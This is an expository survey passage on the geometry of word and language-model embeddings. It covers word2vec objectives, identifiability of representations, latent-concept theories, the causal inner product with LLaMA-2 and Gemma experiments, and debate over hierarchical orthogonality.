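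They looked for a better target by simplifying the SGNS objective, R log σ(x) + F log σ(−x) for a pair with R real and F fake occurrences. When the inner product x is near zero, one can replace the logarithms with their quadratic approximations. Up to a constant and a change of scale, training then minimizes

(R + F)·x²/4 − (R − F)·x.

The minimum is at x = 2(R − F)/(R + F) instead of log(R/F). For "ice" and "solid" in the earlier example, this gives 0.46 instead of 0.47. For "ice" and "sonnet", which never appeared near each other, it gives −2 instead of minus infinity.

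With one fake for each real pair, R/F equals M, and the target becomes

M* = 2(M − 1)/(M + 1).

M* always lies between −2 and 2, so it avoids the logarithm's infinities. For small values it nearly equals PMI, since the first correction is of third order. In the two-attribute case, M* gives offsets of (1.07, 1.04, −1.07, −1.04) for king − queen and (1.04, 1.07, −1.04, −1.07) for man − woman. These are much closer to equal than the raw offsets, so M* keeps most of the logarithm's benefit for parallelograms. Factorizing M* directly gave an accuracy of 66.3%, almost as high as word2vec's.

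So taking the logarithm only works if something also limits its large negative values, as the added 0.01 did in Korchinski and colleagues' comparison.

### The order of learning

Karkada and colleagues then worked out how training reaches its result. To simplify the problem further, they gave each word the same vector in both roles and adjusted the weights of the pairs so that R + F is the same for every pair. The second change reduces the influence of very frequent words, as word2vec does by skipping some of their occurrences. With both changes, the objective becomes an ordinary least-squares fit to M*. The best d-dimensional embeddings use the d eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

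If training starts from very small random vectors, it learns these directions one at a time. The squared size of the embeddings along a direction with eigenvalue λ starts at some tiny value ε, grows exponentially, and levels off at λ. This takes a time of about

τ = (1/λ) · log(λ/ε).

For example, if ε is 0.0001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 100 appears at time 0.14, and one with an eigenvalue of 10 takes about eight times as long, appearing at time 1.15. Training therefore picks up the strongest patterns in the corpus first, and stopping early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Word2vec's own training follows these steps fairly closely, with some mixing between directions.

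On Wikipedia, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. Later ones included warfare, and by the hundredth, the directions had no clear meaning. None of them is simply gender or tense, and the offsets of a relation depend on a handful of the leading directions. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", many of these relate to history or change over time. In the attribute model, the same mixture of eigenvectors for every pair would still give a constant offset, but eigenvectors match nameable attributes much less closely in text than in the model.

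Karkada and colleagues also measured how consistent each relation's offsets were as training added directions, by comparing the part the offsets shared with the part that varied from pair to pair. The shared part grew relative to the varying part at first, as training added the directions that matter for the relation. Most later directions added noise, and the offsets became less alike. Relations whose shared part was stronger at its peak tended to have higher accuracy.

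However, accuracy often stayed high after the offsets had deteriorated. As dimensions are added, words move farther apart, so fewer other words lie close to the right answer. For a question like "France is to Paris as Japan is to what?", the sum can be farther from "Tokyo" than before and still be closer to "Tokyo" than to any other word. Accuracy levelling off in the Wikipedia comparison is therefore not evidence that offsets stay constant in large embeddings.

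### How much rests on independence?

The parallelograms depend on the assumption that attributes have independent effects, which makes M a product and so guarantees the ratio condition. Korchinski and colleagues can relax the other assumptions, namely binary values, a complete vocabulary and the absence of noise, which make the calculations easier, but they can't relax independence in the same way. For example, "consort" is much more common near "queen" than near "king", but gender presumably has little effect on how often it appears near "man" and "woman". The effect of gender on this neighbour therefore depends on royalty, which adds a term to log M that subtraction does not remove. A few such words would add minor noise, but if many words behave this way for the same pair of attributes, they produce a pattern with a large eigenvalue of its own, which a large vocabulary does not prevent.

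Karkada and colleagues (2026) describe the requirement more loosely, as "weakly correlated discrete latent variables". How weak the correlations must be is an empirical question. The Wikipedia tests provide only indirect evidence on it, because they measure accuracy and eigenvalues, not the factors of individual attributes.

Korchinski and colleagues call the model a great simplification of real word statistics. A word with several senses, such as "bank", does not have a single list of attributes. They also leave out attributes that form hierarchies, whose geometry the 2026 paper still describes as unexplained. The account of training covers only embeddings that share one vector between the two roles, and Karkada and colleagues did not compare the results with GloVe. They regard the quadratic approximation and the equal weighting of pairs as real departures from word2vec, but justify them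 by the close match in experiments. They have not yet fully proved the step from random starting vectors to the learning order, though they expect their derivation can be made rigorous.

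## Does next-token prediction also produce parallel offsets?

Word2vec fits counts of neighbouring words, whereas a language model estimates the probability of the next token given all the preceding text. Its last step is still log-linear, since the log of the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the inner product of the text embedding h with the offset between their unembedding vectors u. The proof of the ratio theorem therefore still applies, with texts in place of neighbouring words. If "king" and "queen" have the same probability ratio as "man" and "woman" after every text, and the text embeddings span the space, the two unembedding offsets are equal.

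This condition is harder to meet than the one for word2vec, because PMI divides out each word's overall frequency and a next-token probability does not. Suppose "king" is four times as common as "queen" overall, but "man" is twice as common as "woman". Even if every text changed both ratios by the same factor, the two log ratios would always differ by log 2, so the offsets could not be equal.

### Parallel offsets and proportional log ratios

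Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give the matching condition for parallel offsets. Leaving aside any directions that the text embeddings do not use, the offset between "easy" and "easiest" is a multiple of the offset between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when

log [ P(easy | text) / P(easiest | text) ] = β · log [ P(lucky | text) / P(luckiest | text) ]

for every text, with the same non-zero β each time. A constant offset is the case β = 1. If β is 2, a text after which "lucky" is three times as probable as "luckiest" must make "easy" nine times as probable as "easiest". A negative β also satisfies the condition, although the offsets then point in opposite directions.

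The condition does not depend on meaning. Marconato and colleagues point out that pairs of random character strings could satisfy it. When real words satisfy it, the reason is probably a regularity in what people write.

### Many sets of vectors give the same probabilities

The probabilities leave the vectors partly undetermined. Take any invertible matrix A and any vector v. Multiply every text embedding by A, multiply every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of A, written A⁻ᵀ, and add v to all the unembedding vectors. The score of token t becomes

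(A h)·(A⁻ᵀ u(t) + v) = h·u(t) + (A h)·v.

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and no probability changes.

For example, suppose A maps each text embedding (h₁, h₂) to (h₁, h₂ − h₁). Its inverse transpose then maps each unembedding vector (u₁, u₂) to (u₁ + u₂, u₂). With v = 0, six invented unembedding vectors change as follows.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
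| man | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| woman | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| king | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| queen | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| actor | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| actress | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |

A text's embedding moves from (1, 2) to (1, 1), and "queen" still scores 4. The offsets from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen" both change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so they remain equal. The offset from "actor" to "actress" is still parallel to them and three times as long. But the first two offsets grow from length 1 to length 1.41, and their angle with the offset from "man" to "king" shrinks from 90 degrees to 45.

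Whether two offsets are exactly equal or exactly parallel therefore depends only on the probabilities, as long as these transformations are the only way to change the embeddings without changing the probabilities. But the angle between offsets that are only nearly parallel can change while the probabilities stay the same. For example, the offsets (0, 1) and (0.5, 1) are 27 degrees apart. Stretching the first axis of the unembedding vectors tenfold, and shrinking that axis of the text embeddings to match, turns them into (0, 1) and (5, 1), which are 79 degrees apart.

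Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that offsets that are equal across pairs stay equal under any invertible linear map, but researchers usually support claims about offsets with cosines, which only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve. Since real offsets are at best roughly parallel, their cosines depend on which of the equivalent sets of vectors training reaches. One response is to choose an inner product on principled grounds, as with the causal inner product. Another is to ask which set of vectors training tends to produce.

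### When do all models with the same probabilities share a property?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved in 2021 that, under a diversity condition, the embeddings of two models with the same number of dimensions, d, and the same predictions can differ only by these transformations. The condition requires that the text embeddings span all d dimensions, and that the differences between the tokens' unembedding vectors and that of one fixed token t₀ also span all d dimensions.

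The proof is short. Suppose a second model, with vectors h′ and u′, gives the same probabilities. Comparing each token with t₀ removes the softmax's sum, which leaves

h·(u(t) − u(t₀)) = h′·(u′(t) − u′(t₀)).

Suppose we choose d tokens whose differences from t₀ are linearly independent in the first model, and make these differences the rows of a matrix G. Let G′ hold the same tokens' differences in the second model. Then G h = G′ h′, so h = G⁻¹G′ h′. The matrix G⁻¹G′ is the same for every text, so a single linear map relates the two sets of text embeddings. The unembedding differences must then be related by the inverse transpose of that map.

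Marconato and colleagues give a small example in which diversity fails. Three tokens have unembedding vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so all their differences are vertical. The first coordinate of a text embedding adds the same amount to all three scores, so another model could replace it with any function of the text without changing the probabilities. Four text embeddings that form a parallelogram in one model could then form an irregular shape in the other.

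The same can happen to tokens. If every text embedding is zero along some axis, the vector for "queen" can move along that axis without changing any probability, and its offset from "king" may stop matching the other gender offsets. With tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the text embeddings seem unlikely to leave any axis completely unused. They more plausibly use some axis very little, in which case the probabilities would constrain offsets along it only weakly.

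Marconato and colleagues' first theorem covers models without diversity, and even models with different numbers of dimensions. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps connect the parts of their vectors that affect the scores. So offsets that are parallel within that part of one model are also parallel within the corresponding part of the other, but they may not be parallel outside it.

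The "all or none" theorem concerns a different property, relational linearity. Suppose a text such as "All roads lead to Rome" is followed by the query "What is the written language?" Relational linearity holds for this query if the same matrix and added vector turn any text's embedding into the embedding of that text plus the query, at least in the directions that distinguish the relevant answers. When the property involves only the parts of the vectors that affect the scores, either every model with the same distribution has it or none does. If the models have it, a linear probe can recover the probabilities of the answers from the text's embedding before the query appears.

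The theorem could help explain why a linear property is so common across models, but not why any model has it at all. Marconato and colleagues leave that question open. They also note that plots of the main directions of variation often show parallel offsets in the whole space, which their theorem does not guarantee when diversity fails. Large unconstrained components would dominate such plots, so perhaps diversity holds in practice, or perhaps something in the training or the architecture keeps those components small.

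All of these results assume exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models never have. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that two models can have nearly equal distributions, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, while a non-linear map relates their vectors. Offsets depend on the log ratios between token probabilities, but this divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. Lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a billion adds only about 0.000006 to the divergence but changes the token's log ratio with other tokens by 6.9. The distance between the models' logits, the scores that enter the softmax, is a better measure. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), it limits how much the vectors can differ.

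### A model with latent concepts

Explaining where parallel offsets come from requires assumptions about text. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) describe each token as a list of m binary concepts, such as male or female and royal or common. No two tokens have the same list. A text fixes some concepts of the next token and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The probability of each next token is the probability of its open concepts, given the fixed ones.

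A counterfactual pair is two tokens that differ in only one concept, such as "king" and "queen". Jiang and colleagues call a concept linearly encoded if the offsets of all its counterfactual pairs are positive multiples of the same vector. The offsets must therefore be parallel, but they can differ in length.

Their first theorem has a log-odds condition. For every counterfactual pair of concept i and every text that leaves i open, the model must satisfy

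log [ P(token with value 0 | text) / P(token with value 1 | text) ] = log [ p(Cᵢ = 0) / p(Cᵢ = 1) ],

where Cᵢ is the value of concept i. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", "king" and "queen" must have the same probability ratio as male and female tokens in general. This holds if all concepts are statistically independent and the model has learned the probabilities correctly. It is stricter than the ratio condition, which lets the ratio vary from one text to another as long as it varies equally for all pairs.

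The theorem states that the offsets are parallel after projection onto the space spanned by the embeddings of texts that leave the concept open. The proof implies the stronger result that the projected offsets are equal in length as well as direction, because the right side of the condition is the same for every pair.

However, the projected offset reflects only how common the two values are. If male and female tokens are equally common, the right side is zero, so every projected offset is perpendicular to the whole space it lies in and must be the zero vector. The projection removes the component that responds to texts that settle the gender, such as "The king married the", so the theorem doesn't cover it. Jiang and colleagues leave it out because one token of the pair has probability zero after such texts, and zero has no finite logarithm.

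The analysis also covers concepts that depend on each other. If gender depends directly on n other concepts, a modified log-odds condition confines the projected offsets to a subspace of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. With three such concepts, the offsets can span up to eight dimensions instead of sharing a single direction.

### How gradient descent can align offsets

Jiang and colleagues concede that the log-odds condition is too strict for real language, and they turn to the zero probabilities that the first theorem avoids. A softmax cannot output zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of impossible tokens down. They isolate this effect in a simplified problem with only two texts, one that settles a concept as 1 and one that settles it as 0. If the texts' embeddings are h₁ and h₀, a pair with offset Δ, from the token with value 0 to the token with value 1, contributes to the loss

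exp(−Δ·h₁) + exp(Δ·h₀).

Many directions of Δ can bring this loss arbitrarily close to zero. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent approaches the one that separates the two texts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the embeddings h₁ and h₀, which are the same for every pair, so the offsets of all pairs turn toward it.

Suppose h₁ = (1, 0) and h₀ = (0, −1). The loss is then exp(−Δ₁) + exp(−Δ₂). If training takes very small steps, an offset that starts at (a, b) is, at time t, at

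( log(eᵃ + t), log(eᵇ + t) ).

Two offsets that start at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are initially 90 degrees apart. The angle between them shrinks to about 20 degrees by time 10 and about 2 degrees by time 100.

The simplified loss gives every pair equal weight, but some words are far more common than others. If two offsets start at zero and one pair has a thousandth of the other's weight, then at time 1,000,000 the common pair's offset is (13.8, 13.8) and the rare pair's is (6.9, 6.9). These offsets are exactly parallel, but the common pair's is twice as long, so differences in word frequency would produce offsets that are parallel but not constant.

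A further theorem covers the case where training also changes the text embeddings. If all the vectors start out perpendicular to each other, with the same length within each kind, the token offsets also line up with the difference h₁ − h₀. Random vectors in many dimensions roughly meet this condition. The probabilities alone cannot imply this alignment, because applying A to the text embeddings and A⁻ᵀ to the unembedding vectors preserves the probabilities but can change the angles between text differences and token offsets. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a text difference of (0, 1) stays the same while a token offset of (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), so the angle between them goes from zero to 45 degrees. The alignment therefore depends on training, and Jiang and colleagues use it to derive a result on orthogonality between unrelated concepts.

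The simplified problem leaves out nearly everything else that a language model learns, and the offsets also depend on the training texts. In a small experiment with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained a model only on texts that fix the first two concepts together. The offsets for the second concept were parallel among tokens with the same value of the first concept, but not between tokens with different values. The two concepts separated only when the training data also included texts that fix other combinations.

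*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* also finds that zeros matter a great deal. It builds on a result that a well-trained model's vectors reflect a table recording only whether each word ever follows each context. It finds that concepts emerge as the principal components of a centred version of this table.

### Simulations and LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data from random networks of dependent concepts. The models received lists of concept values with some entries hidden and predicted the full list. The table gives average cosines between offsets for the same concept. In the first two rows, the vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

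| Training data | Between token offsets | Between text offsets | Token with text offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts, complete | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 7 concepts, complete | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden entries | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, some texts and tokens missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some texts and tokens missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

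The concepts were not independent, so the log-odds theorem cannot account for these cosines, and gradient descent is the better explanation. Another optimizer, Adam, gave similar results, and using fewer dimensions lowered the cosines only a little. But the test was fairly easy because all the conditional probabilities that defined the networks were between 0.3 and 0.7. No single concept came close to determining another, whereas in language one often does. The cosines also don't show whether the offsets had equal lengths.

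The alignment was much weaker in LLaMA-2, a language model Meta released in 2023. For 27 concepts, mostly grammatical, token offsets for the same concept had what Jiang and colleagues call "nontrivial alignment", while offsets for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. For each of four language pairs, such as French and Spanish, they also averaged the offsets between the embeddings of 150 sentences and compared the result with each concept's average token offset. The cosine was higher for the matching language concept and related concepts than for unrelated ones.

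A second test used pairs of sentences from the Winograd Schema, a set of puzzles in which changing a word or two changes what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. The cosine between the sentence offset and the offset of the words that differ averaged 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for non-matching ones, with maximums of 0.161 and 0.081. Matching pairs scored higher, as predicted, but a cosine of 0.042 means an angle of almost 88 degrees. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low values to the complexity of language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. Another possible reason is that training did not reach coordinates in which the two kinds of offset line up.

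Both LLaMA-2 tests with sentences compare texts with tokens, so they test the alignment theorem more directly than they test whether token offsets are parallel. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), work from 2025 found that linear maps between a relation's subject and object tend to emerge when the two often occur together in the training data, and not when they rarely do.

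### Which layers do the theorems cover?

The theorems of Marconato and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply to the unembedding vectors and to the text embedding just before the softmax. Most language models also have input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the first layer. In some models these are the same vectors as the unembeddings, so the results carry over. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in models that learn them separately, a token's two vectors are largely orthogonal. Both sets could still contain parallelograms, because a rotation can make the two sets orthogonal without changing the shape of either. But no theorem about the unembeddings guarantees parallelograms among separately learned input embeddings.

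Intermediate layers are harder to analyze because the layers after them apply non-linear functions, which could turn an irregular shape in the middle of the network into a parallelogram at the last layer, or the reverse. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) presents what it describes as the first general-purpose identifiability result for arbitrary internal layers. Under its conditions, the vectors at such a layer are nearly determined up to a rigid transformation, which preserves lengths and angles. Offsets that are nearly parallel in one model that meets these conditions would therefore be approximately parallel in another. The result does not imply that either model has parallel offsets.

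Yao and colleagues show that the freedom to transform vectors without changing a model's output also differs between places within a layer. Attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens, compares vectors called queries and keys by their inner products. In standard dot-product attention, one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the output, just as with text embeddings and unembeddings. The angle between two query offsets can therefore change while the model still computes the same function. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

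## What does the causal inner product add?

Two models with the same probabilities can have different angles between their offsets, so an ordinary cosine between offsets has no fixed meaning. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) choose an inner product so that concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions, and call it the causal inner product. Their framework also connects three things researchers have called linear representation: offsets that share a direction, linear probes that read a concept from a text embedding, and steering vectors that change the concept when added to the embedding.

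### Concepts and their directions

In the framework, a concept is a variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next token. One could intervene on it, for example by changing the output from male to female without changing its language. Each concept has two values, one for each token of a counterfactual pair such as "king" and "queen".

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values has an output. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian, because an output cannot be both French and Russian.

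A concept is linearly represented in the unembedding vectors if its counterfactual pairs have parallel offsets. A vector v in their shared direction is the concept's token direction. Replacing the text "He is the monarch of England," with "She is the monarch of England," changes the odds of a female next word but not the odds for any separable concept. If the embeddings of all such text pairs differ by positive multiples of one vector s, then s is the concept's text direction.

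### Probes and steering vectors

The theorem about probes follows from the model's log-linear last step. If the offset from "king" to "queen" is α·v, then for a text with embedding h,

log [ P(queen | text) / P(king | text) ] = α (h·v),

where α is a positive number that can differ from pair to pair. If the offset is constant, α is the same for all pairs. The vector v therefore works as a linear probe for every pair. It can differ from a probe trained on labelled text. If the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a trained probe for French could pick up gender as well. Pairs such as "king" and "roi" do not differ in gender, so their offsets avoid this problem.

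The theorem about steering concerns s. Adding c·s to a text embedding changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by c times the inner product of s with their offset. Since s comes from texts that differ in gender but not in any separable concept,

s·v > 0, and s·v′ = 0 for the token direction v′ of every separable concept.

Steering along s therefore raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". Steering along v could change both, because v·v′ need not be zero.

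In d dimensions, the two conditions determine s up to its length if there are d − 1 separable concepts whose token directions, together with v, are linearly independent.

### Deriving the inner product

Finding s from texts is difficult because two natural sentences rarely differ in only one concept. The causal inner product makes it possible to compute s from word pairs instead. Any inner product has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The inner product is causal if ⟨v, v′⟩ = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. The vector Mv then meets both conditions on s, so s is a positive multiple of Mv.

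Orthogonality alone does not determine M, which has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. A set of d mutually separable concepts gives only d(d − 1)/2 equations, so d entries remain free. Finding d such concepts would also be impractical, since d is 4,096 in the version of LLaMA-2 that Park and colleagues studied.

They therefore assume that if u is the unembedding vector of a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, then s·u and s′·u are independent for any two separable concepts. For example, knowing that a random token is French tells us little about its gender. The proof only needs s·u and s′·u to be uncorrelated.

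Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, and let the columns of G be the token directions of d mutually separable concepts, scaled to length one under M. Orthogonality then means that GᵀMG = I, so

M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.

The text directions are the columns of MG, which equals (Gᵀ)⁻¹. If their values are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, the matrix (MG)ᵀΣ(MG) is diagonal. Calling it D⁻¹ and solving for Σ gives

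Σ = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.

If D is the identity matrix, Σ = GGᵀ = M⁻¹, and the causal inner product is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b.

The assumptions do not imply that D is the identity. Park and colleagues use the identity in their experiments but state that they have no principle for choosing D. A different D would stretch or shrink the space along each of the d concept directions. These directions would stay orthogonal, but angles between other vectors would change, including the angle between two imperfectly parallel offsets of the same concept.

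Whitening turns the causal inner product into the ordinary dot product. It subtracts the mean from the unembedding vectors and multiplies them by Σ^(−1/2), and it multiplies the text embeddings by Σ^(1/2). This leaves all probabilities unchanged. After whitening, the unembedding vectors have the same variance in every direction, and each concept's token and text directions are the same.

The inverse covariance has another advantage, which does not depend on the assumption about concepts. Suppose an equivalent model has the offsets Ba and Bb instead of a and b, for some invertible matrix B. Its covariance matrix is then BΣBᵀ, and

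(Ba)ᵀ (BΣBᵀ)⁻¹ (Bb) = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b.

The two models therefore agree on all angles between offsets.

### An example in two dimensions

Four of the transformed vectors from the previous section can serve as a complete vocabulary: man = (0, 0), woman = (1, 1), king = (2, 0) and queen = (3, 1). The gender offset is (1, 1) and the royalty offset is (2, 0). Their ordinary inner product is 2, and the angle between them is 45 degrees.

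The mean of the four vectors is (1.5, 0.5). The rows of Σ are (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and those of Σ⁻¹ are (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Multiplying the royalty offset by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2), and

(1, 1)·(2, −2) = 0,

so the two offsets are orthogonal under the causal inner product. Apart from a rotation and the subtraction of the mean, whitening maps each point (x, y) to (x − y, 2y). The four words then form a square with corners at (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2).

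Multiplying the gender offset by Σ⁻¹ gives (0, 4), so the text direction for gender is (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) to a text embedding raises the scores of "woman" and "queen" by 1 and leaves "man" and "king" unchanged. Adding the gender offset (1, 1) instead raises "woman" and "king" by 2 and "queen" by 4, so it makes royal words more likely as well as feminine ones.

### What the framework does not prove

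The framework defines linear representation and derives its consequences, but each theorem assumes that the direction exists. The framework therefore does not prove that gender, or any other relation, has parallel offsets. Any explanation of why the direction exists has to come from the statistics of text or from training.

We need an inner product to measure how close two offsets are to parallel, to compare the directions of different concepts, and to turn a token direction into a steering vector. We don't need one to tell whether two offsets are equal or exactly parallel, because any invertible linear map preserves both properties.

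Yao and colleagues show that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object. If a matrix A multiplies the text embeddings, it also multiplies the steering vectors, but the probes are multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. A probe and a steering vector that are equal in one set of coordinates can therefore differ in another. Matching them consistently requires an inner product that changes with the coordinates.

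Yao and colleagues give the example of a vector that other researchers used to control whether a model refuses requests. Those researchers added the vector to the model's activations at full length. They also removed its direction from the activations, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both interventions worked, and Yao and colleagues object only to treating them as evidence about the same thing. They ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates would leave a claim true.

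### The tests on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the framework on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used the 27 concepts that Jiang and colleagues later adopted: 22 from BATS, four pairs of languages, and a contrast between common and rare synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Both words of a pair had to be single tokens. This excluded "princess", which LLaMA-2 splits into "prin" and "cess", and it left some concepts with few pairs. Gender had 11 and possessive pronouns had four, compared with 63 for plural nouns.

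For each counterfactual pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and used the causal inner product to measure how closely the pair's own offset aligned with that average. As a baseline, they did the same with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs. Counterfactual pairs were clearly better aligned than random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

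The relation between things and their colours passed the test, but repeated colours may have helped. Some colours probably appear several times in its 21 pairs, which include "ant" and "black". If three unrelated tokens are equally far apart, the offsets from two of them to the third form a 60-degree angle. Two offsets that end at "black" can therefore look aligned even if the model has no general direction from things to colours.

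Park and colleagues also compared the average directions of different concepts and found that most were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mainly groups of related concepts, such as the ten verb relations and the four language pairs. Capitalization also overlapped with some language pairs, which makes sense because German capitalizes all nouns.

In LLaMA-2, the ordinary inner product gave results similar to the causal one for most concepts, but the direction for word frequency overlapped with those for many separable concepts. The causal inner product largely removed this overlap. In Gemma-2B, a small Google model from 2024, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, while the causal one still did. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary inner product may fail there because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output.

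The probe and steering tests also agreed with the theory. The direction from French to Spanish distinguished random passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. The steering test added increasing multiples of s = Σ⁻¹v to the embeddings of 15 texts whose next word should be "king". The gender vector raised the log odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change those of "King" against "king". After "Long live the", a large enough multiple made "queen" the most probable next token.

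The 15 texts provide less evidence than 15 independent tests would. Adding a vector just before the softmax changes the log odds of two tokens by the same amount after every text, and that amount is proportional to the vector's size. For a given vector and set of words, the experiment therefore tests only whether one inner product is positive and another is close to zero.

### Why ordinary orthogonality often works

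Jiang and colleagues use their latent-concept model to explain why unrelated concepts are often orthogonal even under the ordinary inner product. They consider two concepts that no chain of statistical dependencies connects. If gender and language are such concepts, learning that the next word is French does not change the odds that it is feminine. If the model has learned the correct probabilities, then

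(h(language known) − h(language open))·(u(queen) − u(king)) = 0,

where the two texts differ only in whether they settle the language. The text offset for language is therefore orthogonal to the token offset for gender. This follows from the probabilities alone, so it holds in any coordinates.

For the two token offsets to be orthogonal, each concept's text and token offsets must also point the same way. Gradient descent tends to produce this alignment in Jiang and colleagues' simplified problem, but the probabilities do not guarantee it. Ordinary orthogonality can therefore appear in one model but not another, as with LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Jiang and colleagues add that the result can fail because one token may correspond to several combinations of concepts.

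In their simulations, even dependent concepts had nearly orthogonal offsets with enough dimensions. They suggest that training makes the inner product between a concept's text and token offsets very large, which requires long vectors. Inner products between the offsets of different concepts stay moderate, so dividing them by the vectors' lengths gives cosines near zero. Near-orthogonal offsets are therefore weak evidence that two concepts are independent.

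### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word is the non-animal counterpart of "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) extends the framework to features such as being an animal. Adding the animal vector to a text embedding should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". All animal tokens must therefore have the same inner product with the vector. With a suitable origin, all other tokens have an inner product of zero with it. The value shared by the animal tokens gives the vector a natural length as well as a direction.

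Suppose that, after whitening, all mammals are at (1, 1), all birds at (1, −1) and all non-animals at (0, 0). The vectors for the three features are then

- animal = (1, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1)
- bird = (1, −1).

Adding the animal vector to a text embedding raises the scores of mammals and birds equally, while adding the mammal vector raises only the scores of mammals.

In this example, the animal vector is orthogonal to mammal − animal and to mammal − bird. Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any hierarchy whose features have exact vectors. They represent a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the polytope whose corners are these features' vectors. For what they call natural categories, the polytope is a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron.

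These results concern sets of tokens, and the mammal vector is not the embedding of the word "mammal". The difference between the mammal and bird vectors does not pair each mammal with a bird, so the extension does not predict offsets between individual words.

The main experiments used Gemma-2B and WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The theory predicts that a word's inner product with a feature vector, divided by the vector's squared length, is one for words with the feature and zero for the rest. For most noun categories, this ratio averaged close to one for category words left out of the estimation and close to zero for random words. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. LLaMA-3-8B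 gave similar results.

### Does whitening create the orthogonality?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the orthogonality and the polytopes appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. The post applied the published code to groups of emotion words and to five nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots for joy and sadness and for the nonsense categories looked much like those for animals. Untrained, random unembedding vectors produced similar plots.

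The post's first explanation is that whitening pushes the tokens' vectors apart as evenly as possible. In two dimensions, for example, it turns any three tokens that do not lie on a line into an equilateral triangle, regardless of training. If the space had enough dimensions for the whole vocabulary, the hierarchy theorem would hold for any made-up hierarchy. Real models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are still nearly orthogonal. Their typical cosine is about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. The post's second explanation is that a few random points in a high-dimensional space almost always form a simplex.

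In a comment replying to an earlier version of the post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Kiho Park pointed out that the plot for joy and sadness had not used an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, so they were neither opposite nor orthogonal. Park agreed that the first version of the hierarchy paper lacked sufficient baselines and described several that the second version added.

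In one experiment, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors, which kept the nested structure of the categories but filled them with random words. The orthogonality remained. To see why in a simplified case, suppose all tokens have orthogonal vectors of length one, the parent vector is the average of 200 random tokens, and the child vector is the average of 50 of these. The inner product of the two averages is 1/200, which is also the squared length of the parent vector. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly orthogonal to the parent, even though the categories are meaningless.

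Park and colleagues then estimated the parent and child vectors from separate sets of words. In the simplified calculation, the inner product of the two averages is now zero, and the cosine between the parent and the difference is −0.45. In Gemma, the shuffled vectors were also no longer orthogonal, but the real ones still were. This is good evidence that the hierarchical orthogonality reflects meaning, since neither whitening nor high dimension would produce it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* attributes the approximate orthogonality to word statistics and argues that it need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

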